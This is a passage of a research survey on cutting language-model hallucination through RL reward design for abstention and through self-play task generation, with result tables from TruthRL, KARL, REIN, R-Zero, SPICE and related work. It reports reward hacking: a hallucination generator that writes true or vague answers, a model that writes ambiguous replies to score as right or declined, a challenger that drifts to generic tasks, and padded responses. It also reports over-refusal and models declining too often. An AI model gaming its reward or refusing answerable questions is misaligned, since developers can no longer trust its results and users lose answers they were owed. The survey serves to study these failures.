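OpenAI disputes the expectation that hallucination will disappear as models become more accurate or learn to search the web. It argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. When a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be. They also regard sorting responses into right, wrong and declined as a simplification, since a person can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the question means.

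### TruthRL's three-valued reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned the penalty of 1 into a training reward. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −1. They trained with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and compared this reward with a right-or-wrong reward that gives −1 for both errors and abstentions.

GRPO with a penalty applies the threshold formula group by group. If a group has T right answers and F wrong ones, its rewards add up to T − kF. An abstention earns 0, which is above the group's average when T is less than kF. That happens exactly when the share of right answers among the attempts is below k/(1 + k). With TruthRL's penalty of 1, training encourages declining whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. (Wei and colleagues describe every group with a right answer in it as discouraging abstention, but by this arithmetic one right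 answer among several wrong ones isn't enough.)

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, in percent. In half of the tests, the model also received documents from a search.

| Documents | Method | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Prompting only | 40.1 | 15.4 | 44.5 |
| No | Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8 | 0.0 | 57.2 |
| No | Three-valued reward | 38.7 | 45.0 | 16.3 |
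| Yes | Prompting only | 48.8 | 7.7 | 43.5 |
| Yes | Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 | 0.2 | 39.5 |
| Yes | Three-valued reward | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. Replacing it with the three-valued reward lowered accuracy by about four points in each setting, but it also lowered the error rate by 41 points without documents and 20 points with them. Because the questions were the same, the change in reward must account for the difference.

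On a subset of questions that almost no method got right, the model with the three-valued reward declined to answer 84.5% of them and got the rest wrong. The model with the right-or-wrong reward got nearly all of them wrong.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so if declining earns a, answering has the higher expected reward only when the model's chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. These results are from the setting with documents.

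| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 15.4 | 26.9 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 33.7 | 15.8 |

The model declined more often as the reward for declining rose. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 should make it withhold answers that are between 50% and 75% likely to be right. The share of questions it answered fell by 9.7 percentage points, 6.1 from right answers and 3.6 from wrong ones, so 63% of the lost answers were right. The formula fits less well for the move from −0.5 to 0, where only 13% of the lost answers were right instead of the expected 25% to 50%. These are separate training runs, so the first match could partly be luck.

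Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for declining to answer is best, but they score models by accuracy minus error rate, the same rule the neutral model was trained on. If the test gave half a point for declining, the model trained with +0.5 would win by about 52 to 49.

### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) accept that the reward should distinguish errors from abstentions, but argue that a fixed three-valued reward can make a model give up too early. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of real Google search queries. With batches of 64, the three-valued reward soon made the model decline every question. Accuracy also fell early in training with batches of 128 and 256.

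A single group shows the cause. Suppose six of eight rollouts are wrong and two abstain. Each wrong answer gets a reward of −1 and each abstention gets 0, so the average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each abstention then has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong answer −0.6. In the first section's example of GRPO, the right answers had an advantage of +1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6, so the algorithm encourages "I don't know" here as strongly as it encouraged the right answer in that example. But none of these rollouts contained a right answer, so training does nothing to make one more likely.

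Reducing the penalty doesn't help when a group contains only two different rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the size of the gap between them, so a penalty of 0.1 gives the same advantages as a penalty of 1.

Gao and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from Llama and from Qwen2.5-7B, then examined the mixed groups that can influence abstention. The most common contained only errors and abstentions. Declining some of those questions is sensible, but "I don't know" fits any question, so encouraging it on hard questions probably makes it more likely on easier ones too. If every rollout eventually declines, every reward is 0, so all advantages are 0 and training cannot teach the model to answer again.

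The model still has more to learn at this stage. A right-or-wrong reward raised Llama's accuracy on NaturalQuestions from 38.7% to 56.3%, and a model that retreats early misses most of that improvement.

This loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, however. Wei and colleagues also tested their CRAG-trained Llama on NaturalQuestions, without documents. It answered 43.8% of questions correctly and 30.9% incorrectly, compared with 43.9% and 49.2% for prompting, so wrong answers fell while accuracy hardly changed. Their training questions and prompts differed from Gao and colleagues', and nobody has established which difference prevented the loss.

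### KARL's boundary-aware reward

KARL makes the reward for an abstention depend on the other rollouts in the group. If at least one of the eight rollouts is right, KARL treats the question as within the model's knowledge, so a right answer earns 1 and an error or abstention earns −1. If none is right, an abstention earns 1 and an error earns −1. KARL estimates what the model knows from the model's current answers, so the estimate changes as the model improves.

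A variant of TruthRL had a similar aim. Before training, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as unknown if all were wrong. Rewarding abstention on those questions lowered the model's truthfulness score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to labels that didn't keep up with the model as it changed. The labels also missed many questions that the model rarely answers correctly, since a question it gets right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of not being marked unknown.

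The next table shows the advantages that GRPO calculates for two groups of eight responses. One group has six errors and two abstentions. The other is the same except that one error is replaced with a right answer.

| Reward | No right answer: wrong | No right answer: declined | One right answer: right | One right answer: wrong | One right answer: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 0 | 0 | +2.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
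| Three-valued | −0.6 | +1.7 | +2.1 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Boundary-aware | −0.6 | +1.7 | +2.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The boundary-aware reward behaves like the right-or-wrong reward when a group contains a right answer and like the three-valued reward when it doesn't. This protects questions the model sometimes gets right, but it doesn't remove the trap, because groups without a right answer push the model towards declining just as strongly.

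For that reason, KARL has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a right-or-wrong reward and half use the boundary-aware one. Groups without a right answer have no effect under the right-or-wrong reward, so the push towards declining is weaker while the model learns to recall more. Some boundary-aware questions are still necessary in this stage, because a model that stops declining altogether leaves no abstentions for later training to reward. In the second stage, all questions use the boundary-aware reward, which turns persistent errors into abstentions.

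This curriculum changes the rewards and draws its questions from the same set throughout. The scoring changes with the model's answers and again halfway through training. The timing of that switch is fixed in advance, and Gao and colleagues suggest that a later version should base it on the model's performance.

Training used 19,200 questions. A text search identified refusals, and a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged only the remaining answers. When the larger model instead sorted answers into all three categories, the trained model learned to write ambiguous responses that could pass as right when they contained the answer and as abstentions when they didn't.

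### Results on NaturalQuestions

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

| Method | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 41 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 56 |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 75 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 72 |

KARL got more questions right than prompting the untrained model did, and it cut errors by more than two thirds. R-Tuning got only 24.8% right. But the untrained model is an easy baseline to beat. Training with the right-or-wrong reward reached 56.3% correct. KARL's accuracy was 13.6 points lower than that, but its error rate was also 27 points lower.

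The best method depends on the penalty for an error. KARL scores higher than the right-or-wrong reward if the penalty is above about 0.5, and higher than the three-valued reward if it is below 1.5. Under the threshold formula, these penalties correspond to thresholds of 34% and 60%. The more cautious three-valued model would better suit a user who wants answers that are at least 75% likely to be right.

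The range is different for Qwen2.5-7B, where KARL is the best choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is between about 0.3 and 0.75. KARL got 26.3% of questions right and 24.2% wrong, while the three-valued reward got 11.9% right and 5.1% wrong and declined to answer 83%. With a penalty of 1, the three-valued model scores 6.8 and KARL 2.1, even though declining 83% of questions looks much like the trap. Gao and colleagues' claim of a better balance is therefore more convincing for Llama.

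### One success in eight

To estimate the knowledge boundary, KARL counts a question as known after a single success, which can be luck. If a model gets a question right 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in eight rollouts is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. When that happens, KARL gives an abstention −1. The table gives this chance for other success rates and group sizes, assuming every rollout attempts an answer.

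| Rollouts | Right 5% of the time | Right 10% | Right 25% | Right 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 34% | 68% | 94% |
| 8 | 34% | 57% | 90% | over 99% |
| 16 | 56% | 81% | 99% | over 99% |

More sampling makes the estimate more permissive, since a single success settles the matter however many failures surround it.

The 57% figure overstates the effect on the model, because a wrong answer also earns −1 under KARL, so declining is never worse than being wrong. A rollout that declines earns 1 if the other seven all fail and −1 otherwise, which averages 2(1 − p)⁷ − 1, where p is the chance that an attempt is correct. An attempt averages 2p − 1. Declining is therefore better when (1 − p)⁷ > p, which holds when p is below about 20%. For the question with a 10% success rate, declining averages −0.04 and answering averages −0.8.

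KARL therefore has an answering threshold of roughly 20%, an unintended result of using eight rollouts per group. The threshold would be about 32% with four rollouts and 13% with sixteen. These figures ignore GRPO's rescaling and assume that the other rollouts all attempt an answer. If half of them decline, successes become rarer and the threshold with eight rollouts rises to about 31%. TruthRL's threshold is 50%, which may help explain why KARL answers more questions and makes more errors.

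Gao and colleagues' own test of group size partly supports this. With four rollouts, accuracy fell to 32.2% and the model declined to answer over half the questions, as expected with a higher threshold. Going from eight rollouts to sixteen should have made it decline less often, but the abstention rate rose slightly, from 40.6% to 42.2%.

### REIN and rewards for confidence

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the same one-success rule in *REIN*, with sixteen rollouts. They chose sixteen to make the estimate more stable, but this also raises to 81% the chance that the 10% question counts as known, as the table shows. When a group contains a right answer, REIN's abstention reward scores declining below a wrong answer (−1 versus 0). On its own, this reward favours answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds about 4%. A separate reward for correct answers carries twice the weight.

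REIN is distinctive in having the model write a reflection on its own draft answer. The model reasons to a draft, judges whether it is reliable, and then either answers or declines. It gets a reward of +1 if the judgment matches the draft's correctness and −1 if it doesn't. This reduces the influence of lucky correct answers, because a model whose drafts are right 10% of the time gains most by calling them unreliable. But the judgment doesn't determine whether the model answers, and the abstention reward may still push it to give an answer it has just called unreliable.

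Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and added the two rewards separately.

| Training on GSM8K | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Wrong drafts judged reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 84.6 | 0.2 | 15.2 | 28 |
| With reflection reward | 85.2 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 19 |
| With abstention reward | 84.3 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 20 |
| With both | 85.0 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11 |

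The abstention reward accounts for nearly all of the fall in wrong answers. The reflection reward mainly improved the model's judgment of its drafts and barely changed how often the final answer was wrong. On GSM8K, those judgments still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as checking agreement among sixteen samples did, with an AUROC of 0.857 compared with 0.849 for sampling.

To check whether the refusals were justified, Huang and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question and classed the question as beyond the model if all 64 were wrong. On GSM8K, 83% of the questions the model refused were beyond it, and it refused 71% of all the questions that were beyond it. This is again a strict test of whether a refusal is justified, because a question the model gets right 5% of the time would almost always count as answerable.

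REIN also addresses a problem seen in the experiments with SUM, where a model may decline to answer only when the prompt offers that option. REIN's training prompt offers "I don't know" as an option in the first phase and drops it in the second. KARL's prompt offers the option throughout.

In Huang and colleagues' comparison, REIN got 85.0% of GSM8K right and 8.8% wrong, against 80.6% and 12.1% for their own version of TruthRL. Besides a different reward, REIN had extra supervised training and the reflection format, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the reward. In the supplementary results, the scores for the untrained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B are identical to those for Llama-3.1-8B on all four tests, presumably through a copying error, so the reported gains for the DeepSeek model are unreliable.

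Confidence-based rewards don't require dividing questions into known and unknown. In a simple version, the model gives an answer and a probability c that it is right, then loses (1 − c)² points if it is right and c² if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is p, its average loss is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is smallest when c equals p. For the question with a 10% success rate, the model does best by reporting 10%, and one lucky success in a group does little harm. After training, the developer can choose a penalty k for wrong answers and withhold every answer whose stated confidence is below k/(1 + k).

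Gao and colleagues cite ConfClip, which builds confidence into the GRPO reward by encouraging confident right answers and penalising confident errors. They object that such methods have no explicit way to abstain and often leave many hallucinations. A confidence threshold applied afterwards would let the model abstain, if its stated confidence stays accurate on new questions. The 2025 preprint describes a different drawback, that a model which reports its confidence literally might tell a user it is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

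### Questions the model fails

The best evidence for this view is that changing only the reward, on the same 19,200 questions, cut Llama's error rate from 43.7% to 11.5%. But Gao and colleagues also kept KARL's reward fixed and changed the questions. They sampled ten answers to each training question from the original model, then built an easy set of questions it answered correctly about 90% of the time and a hard set it answered correctly about 10% of the time.

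| Training questions | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (about 90% right) | 48.5 | 0.5 | 51.0 |
| Standard (about 40% right) | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Hard (about 10% right) | 43.0 | 38.6 | 18.4 |

After training on easy questions, the model almost never declined, and its error rate was higher than with the right-or-wrong reward on the standard set. This happened because KARL rewards an abstention only when all eight rollouts fail. For a question with a 90% success rate, that happens about once in a hundred million groups, so almost every abstention during training received −1. Gao and colleagues accept that teaching abstention requires enough questions the model gets wrong.

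The three-valued reward depends on the tasks in the same way, since it encourages declining only where wrong answers outnumber right ones. This only weakly supports generating tasks, because an ordinary dataset can provide the failures if the model finds much of it difficult. The questions don't have to be unanswerable or artificial, and the hard and standard sets gave nearly the same results, so exact difficulty mattered little once there were enough failures. As the model improves, though, it fails fewer of the same questions, and training then needs a source of harder ones.

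## The view that a model can set its own harder tasks

A GRPO group provides no training signal when all its rollouts receive the same reward. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, this happens in about two in three groups of eight rollouts. At a success rate of 50%, it happens in fewer than one in a hundred. Advocates of self-play therefore want the model to write its own questions and to be rewarded for those it can answer only some of the time, so that the questions get harder as it improves.

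*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of one model from different points in training to measure changes in both its answers and its questions. On questions written by the step-200 version, the model's success rate rose from 55% at step 200 to 85% at step 640, so the old questions had become easy. The step-200 version's success rate fell from 55% on its own questions to 35% on those written by the step-640 version, so the new questions were harder. The model also improved less when the question writer stayed fixed.

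Self-play has produced superhuman Go players, but the rules of Go determine who wins, and there is no similar rule for checking a model's answer to a question it made up. Critics of unchecked self-play expect the model to learn its own mistakes as if they were correct and then use them to grade the next round.

### When the majority decides what is right

R-Zero is the standard example of self-play without outside information. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of a model, a challenger that writes maths problems and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each problem ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If s is the share of answers that agree with it, the challenger earns

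1 − 2|s − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The challenger then writes 8,000 problems, and a filter keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The solver trains on these with GRPO, using the majority answer as the answer key, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose five of ten rollouts give the same wrong answer, three give the right one and two give other answers. The wrong answer wins the vote, so each copy of it has an advantage of +1 and each right answer has an advantage of −1. Training makes the wrong answer more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and reports that false majorities become much more frequent on harder questions, the kind a challenger learns to write. Filtering by agreement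 doesn't solve the problem because an error that most of the answers share will pass, a limitation that *Learning What to Practice* (2026) acknowledges in its own stricter filter.

Huang and colleagues checked R-Zero's answer keys with two stronger models, on different samples of questions. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B.

| Round | Correct keys, by GPT-4o (%) | Correct keys, by Gemini (%) | Average maths score |
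|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79 | 71 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69 | 56 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63 | 49 | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42 | 46.5 |

The keys got worse every round, while the solver's score rose for three rounds before it fell. The gap between the two checkers reached 14 points by the third round, so these figures are uncertain.

Wrong answer keys alone don't seem to explain the decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse when 71% of its keys were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on its own output also makes a model deteriorate more generally. Still, a model can evidently learn from a noisy answer key for a while. In *VisPlay* (2025), which applies similar self-play to questions about images, key accuracy fell from 72% to 61% while the model's accuracy on the first round's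 questions rose from 44% to 49%.

Composing answer keys from smaller parts makes them much more accurate, but their accuracy still falls over successive rounds. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), 90.6% of the composed keys for Bash programming tasks were correct in the first round and 80.6% in the third. For keys the model produced directly, the figures were 7.9% and 0.5%.

### Questions with no right answer

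R-Zero's performance falls much further in longer runs. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran it for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B. By their scoring, the untrained model averaged 46.2 on maths. With R-Zero, the average peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 34.6 by the tenth.

They traced part of the problem to the questions. GPT-5.6-Sol judged 76.5% of the challenger's questions valid in the first round and only 39.5% in the fifth. The rest had missing conditions, contradictions or ambiguous terms. R-Zero's filter made the fifth-round set worse, since only 27.6% of the questions that passed it were valid. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove unclear questions. But a question that makes no sense can divide the solver's answers just as a difficult one does, so it can earn a high reward and pass the filter.

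Li, Huang and colleagues tested whether invalid questions do harm by having GPT-5.6-Sol repair the 507 invalid questions in a set of 1,273. A model trained on the repaired set scored 49.9, while one trained on the original set scored 46.5, hardly better than with no training. The result supports the view that invalid questions do harm, although the repairs came from a far stronger model and may have improved the questions in other ways.

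The challenger also repeated itself. In the fifth round, 59.5% of sampled questions were of three types. R-Zero penalises repetition by comparing wording, so the challenger could avoid the penalty by rephrasing the same problem. The comparison split questions of the most common type into 22 groups, as if they were different problems.

Li, Huang and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, first trains the solver to answer "INVALID" when a question is flawed, using examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol. The solver then responds to each new question nine times, and the majority decides whether the question is valid. The challenger loses reward for invalid questions. A frozen copy of the original model also compares each question with eight others and rejects it if it is essentially the same problem as any of them. With these checks, the maths score reached 51.9 in the tenth round, and at least 94.5% of the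 questions were valid from the fourth round on.

R-Quest is directly relevant to hallucination because answering "INVALID" is a form of abstention. After ten rounds, its solver rejected 86.4% of the invalid questions in a held-out set of 297, while R-Zero's solver never rejected more than 26.1%. But R-Quest's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, rose from 64.8% to only 72.9%, which implies that the solver also rejected about 40% of the valid questions. In this test, Li, Huang and colleagues explicitly told the solver to look for flaws in the questions, so it may refuse less in ordinary use. Even so, the over-refusal is considerable, and readers can't see it from the rise in balanced accuracy alone.

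### A document that only the question writer sees

SPICE takes its questions and answers from documents instead of the model's memory. One model acts as both challenger and reasoner. As challenger, it reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, half of them mathematical, and writes a question with a reference answer from the passage. As reasoner, it must answer without seeing the passage. Liu, Jin and colleagues argue that this solves two problems, because the reference answer no longer depends on the reasoner's memory and the challenger has information that the reasoner lacks.

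The second point matters because a model that sets its own tasks may have the same blind spots when it solves them. When Huang and colleagues had a single model play both roles in R-Zero, 63% of its answer keys were correct in the first round, compared with 71% for two separate models, and the single model's score peaked immediately.

One passage in SPICE gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At step 50, the challenger generated a question that only required looking up the Moon's diameter. By step 480, it had generated a problem about a fictional planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse, with the distance to the star as the unknown. The reasoner has to work out that the ratio of the star's diameter to the moon's equals the ratio of their distances from the planet. The reference answer is the distance to the Sun given in the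 passage.

The reasoner answers each question eight times. If p is the share of its answers that match the reference answer, the challenger earns

exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02).

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of the reasoner's right-or-wrong scores, which is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right.

| Correct answers out of eight | 4 | 3 or 5 | 2 or 6 | 1 or 7 | 0 or 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
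| Challenger's reward | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The challenger therefore receives nearly full reward for questions across a wide range of difficulty and almost none for trivial or impossible ones. A badly formatted question incurs a penalty of 0.1. The reasoner receives a reward of 1 for matching the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Both roles update the same weights.

The documents come from outside, but no outside grader checks the questions and answers the challenger writes from them. A question counts as valid if the program can parse it. The challenger might misread the passage or write a question with two defensible answers, and it would still earn a reward of 1 if the reasoner matched the reference answer half the time. Errors should be rarer than in R-Zero, since copying an answer from a text is easier than solving a hard problem, but Liu, Jin and colleagues don't report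 how many reference answers were right.

### SPICE's gains

The next table gives average scores on eleven reasoning tests. The last column comes from *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reran SPICE and R-Zero on the same four models.

| Model | Before training | R-Zero | SPICE | SPICE's gain over base | SPICE's lead over R-Zero | Lead in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 44.9 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
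| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 48.7 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 25.2 | 10.5 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 32.4 | 11.9 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

SPICE beat R-Zero on every model in both sets of experiments, but by much less in the rerun. This may be partly because Li, Li and colleagues gave SPICE only the mathematical documents. In the original SPICE experiments, that restriction lowered Qwen3-4B's average from 44.9 to 43.2, so it doesn't account for the whole difference.

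Exact ties in SPICE's results are another reason to prefer the smaller estimates. In 19 of the 44 individual results behind its averages, SPICE has the same score as the best competing method. Ties are common on small tests, where few scores are possible, but five of the 19 are on the two AIME competitions, where ties are unlikely because each score is an average over 32 runs.

The most direct test of grounding removed the documents and kept the rest of the method. In this experiment, Qwen3-4B scored 40.7 without documents and 43.9 with them. The untrained model scored 35.8, so about three fifths of the improvement remained without documents.

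### Does SPICE reduce hallucination?

Liu, Jin and colleagues say that grounding "prevents hallucination", by which they mean false questions and answers in the training data. They don't measure hallucination in the trained model. Their eleven tests, seven in mathematics and four in general reasoning, are scored only on correct answers. They don't report an abstention rate or test faithfulness to a document or simple factual recall.

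If the model never declines to answer, higher accuracy means fewer wrong answers, and some of the errors it no longer makes were reasoning hallucinations by Zhao and colleagues' definition. But the results don't show whether the model would decline to guess a birthday or stick to a document it had been given.

SPICE's right-or-wrong reward probably discourages the model from abstaining. Adding TruthRL's penalty for errors might change this. Under that penalty, the model should answer only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. SPICE's challenger aims for questions that the model gets right 50% of the time, so it would be supplying questions at the point where the model should start to abstain. SPICE does not test this combination.

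### Training a detector against a generator of hallucinations

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) address hallucination directly in *Hallucination Self-Play*, but they train a model to detect it. Their detector checks whether a document supports everything in a response. Human-labelled examples are scarce, and a fixed program for writing fake hallucinations soon becomes too predictable, so they train a generator to write unfaithful answers that the detector will miss.

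The detector and generator start from the same model. The detector first trains on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the unsupported passages in model responses. The generator receives a question and passages from HotpotQA and writes a plausible answer that contradicts the passages or adds to them. The detector then checks this answer ten times. If it catches the hallucination in a share r of those attempts, the generator's reward is 1 − r, so a hallucination caught once in ten attempts gives a reward of 0.9. If the detector never catches the hallucination, the reward is zero because the detector has no successful attempt to learn from.

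The generator then stays fixed while the detector trains on a mix of the generator's output and faithful answers from the original model. The detector receives a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. Each training stage uses 10,000 examples, and the main experiment alternates between training the generator and training the detector for three rounds.

The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B on RAGTruth, averaged over question answering, summarisation and descriptions of structured data. Recall is the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags. Precision, which has a different meaning elsewhere, is here the share of flagged responses that contain a hallucination. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

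| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 63.1 | 79.6 | 70.1 |
| Round 1 | 69.9 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| Round 2 | 70.8 | 77.5 | 73.8 |
| Round 3 | 72.4 | 77.2 | 74.3 |

The detector found more hallucinations and raised slightly more false alarms. The final F1 is close to the 74.5 scored by GPT-4o, a much larger model. Most of the improvement came from the descriptions of structured data, where F1 rose from 72.2 to 81.4. On question answering, the only kind of task in the self-play data, F1 rose from 69.7 to 71.1.

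These detectors write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A version of the same model fine-tuned on human labels to give only the verdict scored 78.9 without any self-play, which was higher than the reasoning version scored after three rounds. Self-play improved both versions, and one round raised the verdict-only score to 80.5.

### How the generator gamed its reward

When a generator is rewarded for writing hallucinations that a detector accepts, its easiest strategy is to write true answers instead. Training labels everything the generator writes as a hallucination, so when the detector correctly accepts a faithful answer, the program records a missed hallucination. The generator earns a high reward, and the detector then trains on true answers labelled false.

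Yang and colleagues block this by comparing each response with the reference answer in HotpotQA. The generator earns a reward only if its response omits the correct answer or names people, places or other things that appear in neither the question nor the passages. The generator then learned to earn the reward in another way, by refusing or writing something too vague to be wrong. A vague response meets the first condition because it doesn't contain the correct answer. The researchers added a penalty of 1 for such responses.

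They tried removing these safeguards on Qwen3-4B and read ten responses from each version.

| Safeguards | Genuine hallucinations among ten responses | Responses with a positive reward, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 91 |
| No penalty for vague responses | 7 | 277 |
| No reference-answer or new-name checks | 0 | 500 |

The fall from nine to zero is convincing even in a sample of ten, but the difference between nine and seven could easily be chance. A result of nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, so the amount of mislabelled data in the full method is uncertain.

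The safeguards also mean that the system does not improve entirely by itself. It needs no labels from a stronger model, but it does need human-written reference answers and the human labels in RAGTruth.

### From a better detector to a model that hallucinates less

A detector does not change the model that writes the answers, so that model would still hallucinate as often as before. The simplest way to use a detector is to filter responses, withholding or regenerating those it flags. At the three-round detector's average scores, such a filter would miss about 28 of every 100 hallucinated responses, and about 23 of every 100 responses it flagged would be faithful.

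A developer could train the model itself by using the detector's output as a reward in GRPO, or by using it to choose the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. The detector would have to work on the answering model's ordinary mistakes, which may differ from a generator's deliberate ones. The developer would also have to reward informative answers, because otherwise the model could write answers too vague to be wrong, as Yang and colleagues' generator did. And because a model can learn to exploit the detector's weaknesses during training, the developer would need a different grader to measure the result.

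Yang and colleagues study hallucination detection but do not use their detector to train an answering model. One detector they use for comparison, RAG-HAT, comes from a project whose title describes a "hallucination-aware tuning pipeline" for models that answer from retrieved documents, so other researchers have at least connected detection with tuning. CANOE, which trains on deliberately false passages, reduced unsupported statements in an answering model, but its reward came from a simpler check than a hallucination detector. Neither project shows whether a detector improved by self-play provides a better training signal than an ordinary one.

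### How far can outside checks extend?

Answers are easiest to check when a computer can run them. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has a model set and solve coding tasks and uses Python to confirm the results. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) goes further and uses formal verification, in which a program proves that code meets its specification. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a literature survey by Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), reports that most self-play research stays in such areas. *Dr. Zero* (2026) moves closer to factual questions by training a model to search for answers, but its questions still need short answers that a program can match.

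WIST extends SPICE's approach from a prepared collection of documents to the open web. A user names a field, such as physics, and the model divides it into narrower and narrower topics. The program accepts a new intermediate topic only if it closely matches the title of a Wikipedia article, which is meant to keep out invented concepts. It then searches the web for pages on the narrowest topics, cleans them and runs the same game as SPICE. It records how often recent questions on each topic fell within a useful range of difficulty, and it returns more often to topics where more of them did.

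In Li, Li and colleagues' experiments, WIST scored 43.1 on Qwen3-4B, compared with 41.8 for SPICE. It also scored higher than SPICE on both 8-billion-parameter models, but lower on OctoThinker-3B (24.5 compared with 25.2). So web pages can replace a curated collection with little or no loss in reasoning scores. But a Wikipedia title shows only that a topic exists. WIST doesn't check whether the content of a web page is true, so a false page could supply a false reference answer.

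Tasks without a single right answer are harder still. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) trains models on summaries, plans, long answers and other writing. The challenger writes a task based on a Wikipedia article. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same article, lists what a good response should contain, and grades the solver's responses against that list. The solver doesn't receive the article but can search for information. The challenger's reward is highest when the solver meets half the criteria on average.

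Kwan and colleagues compared three rounds of SCOPE with GRPO on about 9,000 tasks from existing datasets. Their results are averages over eight tests of open-ended work.

| Model | Before training | Existing tasks | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

Self-generated tasks were about as good as existing ones. Some of the gain over the untrained models came from learning the search format, but the models learned that in the first round, and scores kept rising afterward.

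SCOPE's challenger also gamed its reward. Kwan and colleagues require each task to concern its source article and to name things the solver can identify. When they dropped these requirements, the challenger drifted towards generic tasks that had little to do with any article but still earned middling grades. By the third round, Qwen3-8B scored 37.4, slightly below the untrained model. (The solver had its own trick of writing longer and longer responses, which needed a separate penalty.)

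The list of criteria mattered more than the grading. When a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the list instead of the usual 8-billion-parameter one, the average score fell by 2.8 points, whereas changing the grader's size moved it by only 0.7. The smaller model's lists often left out the dates, names and amounts in the article, so any response on the right subject could satisfy them. Outside information therefore helps only if the criteria use it.

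This way of grading has a serious gap as a check on hallucination, because a response earns credit for each criterion it meets but loses nothing for a false statement that no criterion covers. Kwan and colleagues report higher accuracy on short factual questions, where the model could also search, but they don't count unsupported statements in the long responses that SCOPE trains models to write.

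## Does adapting or ordering the tasks add anything?

To test a curriculum fairly, researchers train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with the same reward and number of steps, but adapt or order the tasks for only one copy. If the curriculum works by changing the reward, they keep the reward fixed for the other copy, the control. Without such a control, a curriculum can look effective because it came with more data or longer training. Ding and Ye fairly compared easy-to-hard with random order on Sudoku and programming, but they measured accuracy, not hallucination.

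Few hallucination experiments come close to isolating the effect of adapting or ordering the tasks. One study of image descriptions compared training on sorted data with training on the same data shuffled. The ablations of KARL and Hallucination Self-Play keep the amount of training equal, but neither isolates every change. Auto-CEI's curriculum also added extra training, and the control for HaluCheck, a hallucination detector, may have used different data.

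### Auto-CEI's moving threshold

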